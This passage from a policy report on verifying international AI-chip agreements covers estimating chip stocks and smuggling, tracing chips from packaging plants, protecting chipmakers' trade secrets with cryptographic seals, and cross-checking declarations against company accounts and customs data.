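Even the production total can be badly wrong when outsiders estimate it. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a figure, according to the *Changelog* for Epoch's sales data. The difference is about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch's model also put Nvidia's sales of Blackwell chips up to October 2025 about 15% below the company's own count. Factory declarations would remove most of this error.

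The table gives figures for the end of 2025, which have since grown. If the total sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

### Traced and untraced chips

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google has about a quarter. An inventory that began with these five would cover most of the stock with very few declarations.

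Many of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents held by other owners belong to smaller cloud companies and national AI projects, and Tesla has said that it had 120,000. Epoch AI now lists smuggled chips separately. If its middle estimate of 660,000 came entirely out of this group, 2.7 million would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

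Epoch AI mostly doesn't trace individual chips to their owners. It starts from total sales and divides them among owners, using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. The "other" group is whatever remains, so the holdings always add up to the sales total, even if an owner has lost or resold thousands of chips. Mistakes in the subtraction can also count chips twice. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its ownership data reports that in April 2026 it removed about 1 million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips that it had double-counted. Under an agreement, factories and owners would report separately, so a mismatch would be evidence of missing or misreported chips.

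Finding the data centers that hold the chips is harder than identifying who owns the chips. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had identified sites holding 15% of the chips. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

The agreement also needs a rule for who declares a chip when more than one party has a stake in it. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre, and a cloud company may own chips that an AI developer uses around the clock. The simplest rule would be that whoever physically holds a chip declares it and names the owner. If declarations included serial numbers, software could find any chip that two parties had declared.

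### The handover at the packaging plant

After a chip's final test, the plant lists it in its own account, and when the chip ships, the plant adds the customer and destination to the record. The chip moves to the recipient's account only after the recipient confirms its serial number on arrival. If the recipient doesn't confirm within, say, 30 days, the verification body asks the sender where the chip is.

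A chip's "customer" can mean any of several companies. TSMC may deliver a packaged chip to a server assembler in Taiwan on Nvidia's orders, and the assembler then ships the finished server to a cloud company in the United States. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in its fiscal year to January 2026 came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It identifies end customers partly from purchase orders and product specifications, so even the designer has only an estimate of where its chips go.

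Each handover therefore needs its own receipt, down to the company that installs the chips. The assembler would also have to record which chips went into which server, because a buyer who doesn't open the case can see only the server's serial number.

A receipt shows only that somebody signed for the goods. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold up to $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), that company could not have stored or used so many. A verification body could check for such a mismatch early by comparing a buyer's receipts with the floor space and electricity supply of its data centres.

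Inspectors could also count the chips on site. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Although nobody has proved that the other roughly 50,000 went to China, the comparison gave investigators a specific number of chips to look for. It is the same calculation as comparing production with inventories, applied to one owner.

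Public allegations of chip smuggling add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's higher estimate depends heavily on a guess that investigators have detected around a quarter of the smuggled chips. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, so the estimate is very uncertain.

### Unsold and written-off chips

Nvidia had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025 and Chinese orders for more than 2 million (Gülen 2026). It made about 250,000 more H200s by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for China to approve imports. If it sold none in the meantime, it had about 950,000 in stock, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

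CoreWeave held about 852,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. An inventory that covered only data centres would have missed a stock larger than CoreWeave's in warehouses. Chip designers should therefore declare unsold chips by serial number and location, like any other holder.

Financial accounts are a poor substitute for a count of chips. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, but that figure includes materials and unfinished products as well as finished chips. A company can also write chips down to zero while still holding them.

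After the United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. In late July the US government began reviewing licences for H20 sales, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia also sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, or roughly 40,000 chips at about $12,000 each. If an inventory had counted the written-off chips as destroyed, those 40,000 would have returned to the market without appearing in anyone's declared stock. The MIRI draft's rule that chips count as destroyed only when their destruction is certified would have prevented this.

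### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

Even a correct production figure may not show where the output goes. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC, although US export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support its case, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm*.

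Estimates of how many Ascend 910 dies Huawei acquired from TSMC differ by almost a million. CSIS's figure of more than 2 million came from government officials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, while SemiAnalysis puts the number above 2.9 million. Each of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips uses two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips if none failed. CSIS estimated about 750,000 chips, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

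TSMC's dies were a large part of Huawei's supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die model. Those shipments needed about 2 million dies. The larger estimate of TSMC's dies would have covered all of them, so Huawei's Ascend shipments are weak evidence of how many dies China's own fabs made.

TSMC could have declared all this output accurately, including the paying customer, because the deception concerned what happened to the chips afterward. According to industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), a third party orders the chips and ships them to China, where others separate them and package them into AI processors.

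The dies also left TSMC before an agreement would count them as produced chips, so an inventory that starts at final test would have no entry for them until a Chinese packaging plant declared the finished processors. To close this gap, the packaging plant named in the shipping record should confirm that it has received the dies, as buyers do for finished chips.

TSMC also had a clue in its own files. It had made the original Ascend 910 for Huawei before the restrictions, and the new die closely resembled it. A fab that compared each new layout with those of barred customers might have questioned the order before making the first wafer.

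### Chips made before the agreement

Unlike new chips, chips made before the agreement cannot carry a complete record from the factory onwards. Companies may have merged, closed, sold old servers through brokers or kept incomplete serial-number records. Epoch AI starts its count in 2022 and has little data on some later chips. Its estimates of how many older Amazon chips shipped in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million.

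Chip failures make past inventories especially hard to reconstruct. A state that can't find 100,000 old chips may say, perhaps truthfully, that they broke and it threw them away. The verification body can insist on seeing the remains of new chips that fail, but not of chips scrapped in 2024. Repair and warranty records from designers and server makers would show whether the claimed failure rate was unusual, though not what happened to a particular chip.

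Scher and colleagues separate finding existing chips from tracking new ones, and assign the search for existing chips to intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking new chips works, this search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins.

The old stock's share of the total shrinks as chips counted at the factory gate accumulate, but an agreement that limits production slows this down. If output had been growing by a factor $g$ a year and the agreement fixes it at a share $c$ of its rate on the starting day, the old stock's share after $t$ years is

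$$\frac{1}{1 + c\,t\ln g}$$

With $g = 2.5$, and ignoring chips that wear out, the old stock's share of all computing power would be:

| Production after the agreement starts | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| Stays at the starting rate | 52% | 35% | 21% |
| Falls to half the starting rate | 69% | 52% | 35% |
| Stops | 100% | 100% | 100% |

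If 5% of the chips were undeclared at the start, they would make up less than 1% of the total after two years of continued growth, but still 5% if production stopped. Old, hidden chips would therefore matter longest under the agreements that restrain production most. Ageing would reduce the problem, since Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, but an owner who couldn't buy replacements would have good reason to keep old chips running.

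A shrinking share of hidden chips is reassuring if the parties mainly care about the balance of computing power between them. It is much less reassuring for a ban on large training runs, where the absolute number of hidden chips matters. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could in principle reach the MIRI draft's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in 28 hours, however many chips the rest of the world had declared.

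## Protecting trade secrets in production declarations

The monthly declaration described earlier would give a verification body much of the information that a chipmaker hides from its rivals. An agreement therefore needs rules on who may see each figure. Most of these rules make the declarations harder to check, because they keep some figures hidden.

### Which figures are sensitive, and to whom

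Competitors and customers would most like to know a plant's yield, and they could work it out even if no field reported it. In April the hypothetical plant finished 9,600 wafers and made 436,800 good dies. Anyone can open one of its chips, measure the die and calculate that 65 fit on a wafer, so the yield is

$$\frac{436{,}800}{9{,}600 \times 65} = 70\%$$

If a declaration revealed a plant's yield on one chip, a rival could estimate the plant's defect density and predict its yield on other chips. A customer choosing between two foundries could use the yield figure to bargain for a lower price.

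Rival chip designers would look for customer allocations, meaning how much of a scarce production line each customer has booked. If AMD knew Nvidia's packaging bookings for the next quarter, it would know roughly how many chips Nvidia could sell.

Expansion plans interest investors and suppliers. A toolmaker that knew a memory company had to fill a new building by June could hold out for a higher price. Listed companies also have to follow disclosure rules. This was one of the Korean firms' worries about answering American questions on expansion in 2021, according to The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request*.

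Process details, such as recipes and materials, matter most to states trying to catch up. A declaration doesn't need to include them, but a full list of tools gives hints about how a fab builds its chips.

The fields of the sample declaration might be sorted like this, from least to most sensitive:

| Fields | Who could exploit them | Who should see them |
|---|---|---|
| Plant address, operator, signature (1, 12) | Almost nobody | All parties |
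| Total computing power (9) | Investors, who could predict sales | Verification body monthly, all parties yearly |
| Installed capacity (3) | Rivals and customers | Verification body, with rounded figures for all parties |
| Planned expansions (2) | Investors and suppliers | A few named staff until the company announces them |
| Good dies, HBM stacks, packages (6, 7, 8) | Competitors, who could work out packaging yield | A few named staff |
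| Product mix, buyers and quantities (5, 10) | Rival designers | A few named staff |
| Tool list (3) | States trying to catch up | A few named staff |
| Wafer counts (4) | Competitors and customers, who could work out die yield | Inspectors at the plant |
| Recipes and wafer maps (not in the declaration) | Competitors and states trying to catch up | Inspectors at the plant, only in a dispute |

A correction (field 11) would take the grade of the figure it corrects.

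Deleting a single field often fails to protect it, because readers can calculate the missing figure from the others. If the plant left failed packages out of its April report, a reader could still divide the 1,200,000 HBM stacks it used by eight stacks per package to get 150,000 packages, then subtract the 142,500 that passed to find that 7,500 failed.

### The American request of 2021

During the chip shortage, the US Commerce Department, acting through BIS (2021), put 13 questions to chipmakers and their suppliers and another 13 to chip buyers in its *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. It asked chipmakers to list their nodes, their inventories in days, any spare capacity and any plans to expand. For the products with the longest order backlogs, it also asked them to name the top three customers and each one's share of sales. Companies could file a confidential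 version alongside a public one. The questions did not cover yields or wafer starts, so the request was less intrusive than a monthly production declaration would be.

The Biden administration's request for chipmakers' supply chain data met resistance in Taiwan. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customer names to foreign governments.

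South Korea's industry ministry expressed concern about the scope of the request. An unnamed source, quoted in Competition Policy International's *South Korean Chip Makers Will Omit Handing Detailed Data to US*, said a leak would "make it really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another".

Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to compel answers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, and called the chief executives of the big producers. All the major chipmakers agreed to respond, but according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*, TSMC included no customer-specific information, and Samsung, after consulting the Commerce Department, left out its customers because of its contracts. China Daily (2021), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the companies that had filed by the deadline also withheld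 production volumes, and that TSMC left most of the form blank.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) nevertheless called the answers high quality. The department had received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major producer, and was still pursuing companies whose answers lacked detail. The two accounts may differ because reporters could see only the public versions. The department published no individual company's figures, only aggregate findings such as a fall in buyers' median inventory from 40 days to less than five.

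Customer names were the main sticking point in the 2021 request, and field 10 of the sample declaration requires them. Unlike that request, an agreement could have each party pass a law that overrides confidentiality clauses in chipmakers' contracts, so that a company could report a buyer as required by law without breaching its contract.

### Secrecy laws and competition law

Those new laws would also have to amend existing ones. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology covers a list of "national core technologies", which includes advanced memory processes. A company needs government approval to export a listed technology that it developed with state research money, and must notify the government before exporting any other listed technology. The government has read the list broadly. In 2018, after former workers and their families had sought workplace-safety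 reports on Samsung's chip plants, an official panel found that the reports contained core technology.

Taiwan amended its National Security Act in 2022 to make passing core technologies to China punishable by up to 12 years in prison. These technologies include chip processes at 14 nm and below. In July 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT.com reported the first such case. Prosecutors accuse a former deputy head of a TSMC unit of copying 21 confidential documents, some of them on core technologies, in an attempt to pass them to China.

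Neither law is aimed at wafer counts, but a tool list or a yield figure is closer to what they prohibit disclosing. The danger is greatest in Taiwan, because a TSMC manager who signed a declaration might be sending it to a body with China on its council. The law should name the exact fields that are exempt and leave recipes under the ban.

Competition law is a separate problem. If memory companies know that their rivals aren't expanding, they can hold back their own output and keep prices high without meeting. Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices, and Micron escaped prosecution by cooperating. Today the same three companies make nearly all HBM.

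Reporting to an official body is much less risky than exchanging figures directly, as long as companies don't get their rivals' figures back. US competition agencies used to have a rule of thumb for data sharing among competitors, written for health care but used more widely. It treated a survey as safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm supplied more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023. Statistics on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have failed it because there are only three producers and SK hynix accounts for 50%.

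### Totals, secrecy grades, reading rooms and auditors

The simplest protection is to publish only totals, but this works badly in an industry with so few firms. South Korea's HBM total would combine two companies' output, so each could subtract its own and learn the other's. Taiwan's CoWoS total would essentially be TSMC's figure.

Totals also weaken the material balance. If a packaging plant declared only that it had made 1 million H100-equivalents, inspectors couldn't tell whether 1.8 million HBM stacks were missing, because the plant would need 3.2 million stacks to make them all as B300s and 5 million to make them all as H100s. Rounding can also hide production. If a 3 nm fab rounded its capacity to the nearest 5,000 wafers a month, its declaration could be off by up to 2,500 wafers a month, enough to make nearly 5.5 million H100-equivalents of Rubin chips a year.

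The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, sorts confidential information into three grades by how much its release would harm a state or company. Releasing information in the lowest grade would be "prejudicial", releasing information in the middle grade would cause substantial damage, and releasing information in the highest grade would cause serious damage (OPCW, 2019). Customer lists, the quantities each customer bought and process parameters may all fall in the highest grade, and a plant can usually keep them on site and show them only during an inspection.

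The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty, allows only staff who need the information to see it and binds them to secrecy for five years after they leave. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is given access to confidential files about its plants. In its handbook for member states, the OPCW (2008) told governments to deliver confidential declarations by hand, to a particular room, in front of two staff members.

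These rules protect documents from outsiders much more than from other members. The annex requires the organisation to give member states the declarations they need to be confident that others are complying. The same requirement in an AI agreement would send TSMC's figures to Beijing and SMIC's to Washington. To avoid this, members would have to accept summaries and rely on the body's analysts more than either government might like.

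The annex also says the organisation is not liable for leaks by its staff. A chipmaker with billions of dollars at stake would probably want a compensation fund. The body should also bar its staff from trading chip shares.

Keeping both wafer and die counts at the plant, as suggested earlier, hides more than is needed to protect yield data. Yield can't be calculated without the wafer counts, so a fab could report its count of good dies to the body and keep only the wafer counts in an on-site reading room. From its own office, the body could still check die counts against memory and package counts. But the plant would have time to rewrite the wafer records between visits.

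An independent accounting firm could see the figures from the fab, the memory company and the packaging plant, and report only whether they balance. Rivals would not see each other's data, which also helps with competition law. But the parties would have to trust a firm that may be paid by the companies it audits, and whose staff are subject to the laws of the country they are auditing. For years China kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, until a deal in 2022 gave them access.

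### Sealing a figure

A plant can commit itself to a figure without disclosing it by making a fingerprint of the figure, as suggested earlier for wafer maps, with a hash function that nobody can practically reverse. *Demonstrative Verification* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the example of a state that publishes fingerprints of its 200 empty missile silos, each made from the silo's name and a random number. A public random draw later picks one of the fingerprints. The state reveals the name and number behind it, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to check it.

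The hypothetical plant could seal its April wafer count in the same way:

1. It writes "April, finished wafers, 9,600" and adds a long random number.
2. It computes the fingerprint and sends only that to the verification body.
3. In August, inspectors read the scanner counters, which suggest that the plant finished about 10,400 wafers in April.
4. The body demands that the plant open the seal. The plant reveals the text and the random number, and the body checks that they produce the fingerprint it received.

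Because of the seal, the plant has to explain 800 extra wafers, enough for about 17,000 chips. Without it, the plant could reply that it had finished 10,400 wafers at a yield of 65%, which would still fit the 436,800 good dies it declared.

Without the random number, a rival could compute the fingerprint of every possible answer in a moment, because the plant can't finish more than about 20,000 wafers a month. The fingerprint also has to be long. UNIDIR prints only the first eight of the 64 characters, which is fine for an illustration, but there are only about 4.3 billion eight-character codes, so a cheating plant could try random numbers until a false figure gave the same one.

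In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a larger version for North Korea, which might fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would be used as a target list. Their scheme hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single code stands for the whole declaration. The state can later open one entry by revealing it along with a few neighbouring fingerprints. Opening one of a plant's 144 entries for a year (12 fields a month) would take at most eight of these fingerprints. Each new declaration can also include a fingerprint of the last, so that nobody can replace an old one unnoticed.

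Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to show that a sealed account is true. Figures opened only in a dispute can't be used for routine checks, because something else has to raise suspicion first. Opening a few at random would help. If two of a year's twelve wafer counts were false and inspectors opened three, they would have a 45% chance of opening at least one false figure, though they would still need physical evidence to recognise it as false. The agreement should treat a refusal to open a seal as a violation.

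### Proving that totals add up

Another kind of seal lets outsiders check a sum without seeing its parts. The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published it in 1991. Suppose three memory companies delivered 400,000, 300,000 and 200,000 HBM stacks to a packaging plant. Each company counts in units of 100,000 and seals its figure $v$ with a secret random number $r$. The seal is the remainder when $2^v \times 3^r$ is divided by 23.

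| Company | $v$ | $r$ | $2^v \times 3^r$ | Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 144 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 17,496 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 324 | 2 |

The body multiplies the three seals to get 192, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. The companies then reveal only their total, 9, and the sum of their random numbers, 13. Since $2^9 \times 3^{13}$ also leaves a remainder of 8, the total is consistent with the seals. If the companies had claimed a total of 8, the remainder would have been 4. The method works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

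Anyone could break these seals by trial and error, so a real system would use a prime hundreds of digits long. The companies also need to add up their random numbers privately. One company can add a secret offset to its own number and pass the result on, then subtract the offset once the others have added their numbers.

A company could still lower the total by sealing a negative delivery. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so sealing a 10 has the same effect as sealing −1.

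A zero-knowledge proof closes the loophole by showing that a hidden number isn't negative. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains the general method. The prover writes a calculation as a set of equations and convinces the verifier that it knows values satisfying all of them, without revealing the values. The same method could prove that a plant's wafers, dies and packages balance. The computing required would be minor, since researchers already use such proofs on neural networks with millions of parameters, and a plant's balance takes a few dozen sums.

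The drawback of a proof is that inspectors see only a pass or a fail, so they can no longer notice a suspicious run of corrections or a yield that never varies.

### How much of this is really secret

Opponents of disclosure see it as a way to take trade secrets without spying. In 2021 Alex Fai, a senior opposition lawmaker in Taiwan, asked whether TSMC could stay competitive if it gave Washington all the information it wanted. Chinese commentators also objected, seeing TSMC's cooperation as a threat to China. Sravan Kundojjala, an analyst at Strategy Analytics, disagreed, telling the South China Morning Post that there "isn't much of a threat".

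Analysts already publish much of this information, which is the usual answer to such fears, but that answer is largely right for capacity and much weaker for yield. Despite the gag order on TSMC's packaging suppliers, the trade press reported in June 2026 that the company was speeding up its CoWoS expansion. Outsiders also estimate how much packaging each big designer uses. They can estimate yield only within a wide range, and exact monthly figures would be far more useful to a rival than those estimates.

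The objection that declarations enable espionage is strongest when they come close to disclosing process technology. The documents stolen in the Taiwanese case allegedly covered technologies that the government considers critical, and a spy could learn almost nothing about those from a count of finished chips. Declarations should therefore exclude process recipes, and the tool list should get more protection than it seems to need.

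States have their own secrets to protect, including chips for their armed forces. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Nuclear negotiators faced the same conflict and moved gradually. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

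Chip declarations could follow the same path. In the first year, parties might disclose only addresses and rounded capacities, while every plant sealed its full monthly figures and kept the supporting records. If the parties later agreed to disclose more, inspectors could open the sealed figures going back to the first month.

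## Cross-checking declarations against public and commercial data

Investors, trade reporters and research groups already estimate chip production, so a verification body that receives only part of a plant's figures can compare them with those estimates. The estimates are made for other purposes, though, and each measures something slightly different from what a plant would declare.

### What company accounts can test

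TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each node every quarter. Dividing that by the price of a wafer gives an estimate of output:

$$\text{wafers} = \frac{\text{revenue from the node}}{\text{price per wafer}}$$

In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer, which gives about 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

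The revenue figure is reliable because auditors examine it and a listed company that falsified it would risk prosecution. TSMC gives each node's share as a whole percentage (28% for 3 nm that quarter), so rounding can shift the result by at most about 2%. The price is less reliable because it varies with the customer, order size and process version, and TSMC doesn't publish it.

SemiAnalysis's separate estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 show how much this matters:

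| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Epoch AI's wafers | SemiAnalysis's wafers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 | 13% |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 | 6% |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 | 11% |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 | 4% |

Epoch AI's figure is higher every time, which points to a systematic cause. Epoch AI suspects the cause is its use of a fixed wafer price. If SemiAnalysis's counts are right, the average wafer cost between $20,800 and $22,700, depending on the quarter.

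A verification body could avoid guessing the price by dividing revenue by the declared number of wafers. If TSMC had declared 300,000 wafers for the fourth quarter, its revenue would have averaged $26,700 per wafer, well above any price in Epoch AI's range. TSMC would then have to explain which customers paid that much, and its invoices would show whether they had.

Checking declarations against revenue works only for wafers that were sold. A fab that made chips for its government without payment would show no revenue from them, and a state-owned company may publish no breakdown by node.

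Rising prices can also be mistaken for rising output. Over two years, price increases accounted for two-thirds of the growth in the value of Asian semiconductor exports and higher volumes for one-third, according to a report covered by The Asset. In January and February 2026, the value of China's chip exports rose 72.6% from a year earlier while the number of chips rose 13.7%, according to Chinese customs data reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). The average price had therefore risen by about half, and treating the growth in value as growth in output would overstate output growth about fivefold.

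The same method works for finished chips, and in one case the estimates can be compared with Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million from revenue and prices. Its total was within about 2% of Nvidia's, but only because the two errors mostly cancelled. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the estimate was about 7% too low in computing power. Company accounts are therefore a better check on a firm's total sales than on its mix of products, which is needed for an agreement that counts H100-equivalents.

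Estimates are much less precise where companies disclose less. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates 791,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% range of 676,000 to 930,000. Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes, and the estimate for its TPU v5e in the same quarter was 358,000, with a range of 216,000 to 535,000.

### From one memory company to the whole market

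Samsung, SK hynix and Micron don't consistently publish their HBM revenue, so Epoch AI works from whichever company has said most:

$$\text{HBM market} = \frac{\text{one company's HBM revenue}}{\text{its share of the market}}$$

Micron said its HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter ending in August 2025. Counterpoint Research's figures imply that Micron's market share that spring was about 21%. Dividing $2 billion by 0.21 gives total HBM revenue of about $9.5 billion, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter.

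Small errors in a company's market share matter most when the share is small. If Micron's true share was 18%, the market was worth $11.1 billion, or 17% more. A three-point error in SK hynix's 64% share would change the result by only 5%. But SK hynix reports its HBM revenue as a rough share of its DRAM revenue (about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth), which adds another error.

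The calculation is also not fully independent, because Counterpoint had to estimate the revenue of all three companies to work out Micron's share. Dividing Micron's revenue by that share largely recovers Counterpoint's own estimate of the market. Epoch AI warns that the share estimates may be inaccurate. Epoch AI's annual totals are better supported because they match the market sizes Micron has given, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

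Converting dollars into stacks adds a spread of about 20% even if the market figure is exact. At Epoch AI's prices, $9.5 billion would buy between 15.5 million and 18.8 million stacks of the size used in a B300.

### How far packaging estimates spread

TSMC doesn't publish revenue for CoWoS, so packaging estimates can't start from a revenue figure. Epoch AI takes analysts' figures for capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. For the end of 2026 it uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report by Taiwan's TechNews, gives 130,000, with 260,000 planned by 2028.

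Part of the gap may come from timing, since the higher figure dates from September 2026, after months of reports that TSMC was speeding up its expansion. The sources may also differ on whether to count work that TSMC sends to other packagers. Some of these numbers are weakly sourced. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes that forecast to "market chatter" when equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders.

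Suppose TSMC could package 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If that capacity grew steadily to 100,000 by the end of 2026, TSMC could package about 1.02 million wafers during the year. If it grew to 130,000, TSMC could package 1.2 million, and the extra 180,000 wafers would be enough for about 2 million B300s, or 5 million H100-equivalents. A declaration at the lower figure would look reasonable to outsiders even if the higher one were true, and the hidden chips would have a quarter as much computing power as all the AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Fabs and memory companies would also have to hide the parts for those chips, so the material balance would be a far better check than analysts' estimates.

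### Customs records

Customs offices record goods at the border, which gives a verification body figures from a second government. The main weakness of these figures is that their categories are too broad. Nvidia classifies its accelerators under code 8473.30, for computer parts, and its servers under 8471.50. Tom's Hardware noted that these codes alone can't distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop.

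Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of global AI computing power since 2022 at 72%, using AI Chip Imports data, published in October 2026, that combine customs records with estimates of domestic production. The method relies on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, according to 何 (2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*). In the first half of 2026 the American share rose to 78%. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A declaration that gave only the number of chips would make China look much closer to the United States in computing power than it is.

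The method will weaken as packaging spreads. Once Amkor's plant in Arizona is working, a chip could go from an Arizona fab to an American data centre without crossing a border, so no customs office would record it.

Trade through intermediate ports also distorts the totals. Hong Kong makes very few chips, but it ranked first in the world for chip exports in 2023, with $194 billion or 20% of the total, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Most of its exports had arrived from somewhere else, so adding up every country's exports counts the same chips more than once. Taiwan poses a different problem because BACI, a widely used trade database, includes it in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (World Trade Atlas, 2026), so an analyst has to use Taiwan's own records or those of its trading partners.

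Monthly figures are also noisy. In Federal Reserve (2026) data, world imports of AI-related goods fell 17% between January and February 2022, probably because February is short and factories close for the Lunar New Year. Declarations are therefore best compared with data covering at least a quarter.

Customs data are most useful when two governments record the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all H100 servers at about $35,000 per chip, it would amount to roughly 90,000 chips.

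Such gaps can have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries record their next stop, so a server that travelled from Malaysia through Singapore could appear in one set of figures and not the other. A mismatch is a reason to ask for the shipping papers. Either government could alter its records or stop publishing them, but both would have to do so to hide a trade completely.

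Individual shipment records are more precise but reveal much less of the smuggling. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched them for restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026) identifies 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 each, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling would be worth around $16 billion, over a thousand times as much. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

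The same records can work well for a legal importer. C4ADS cites $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports by Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, between 2022 and 2025. That works out to about $34,000 for each of the 136,000 or more GPUs Megaspeed imported, a plausible price for chips in servers, so the value and the quantity support each other.

### Tool sales, teardowns, satellites and electricity

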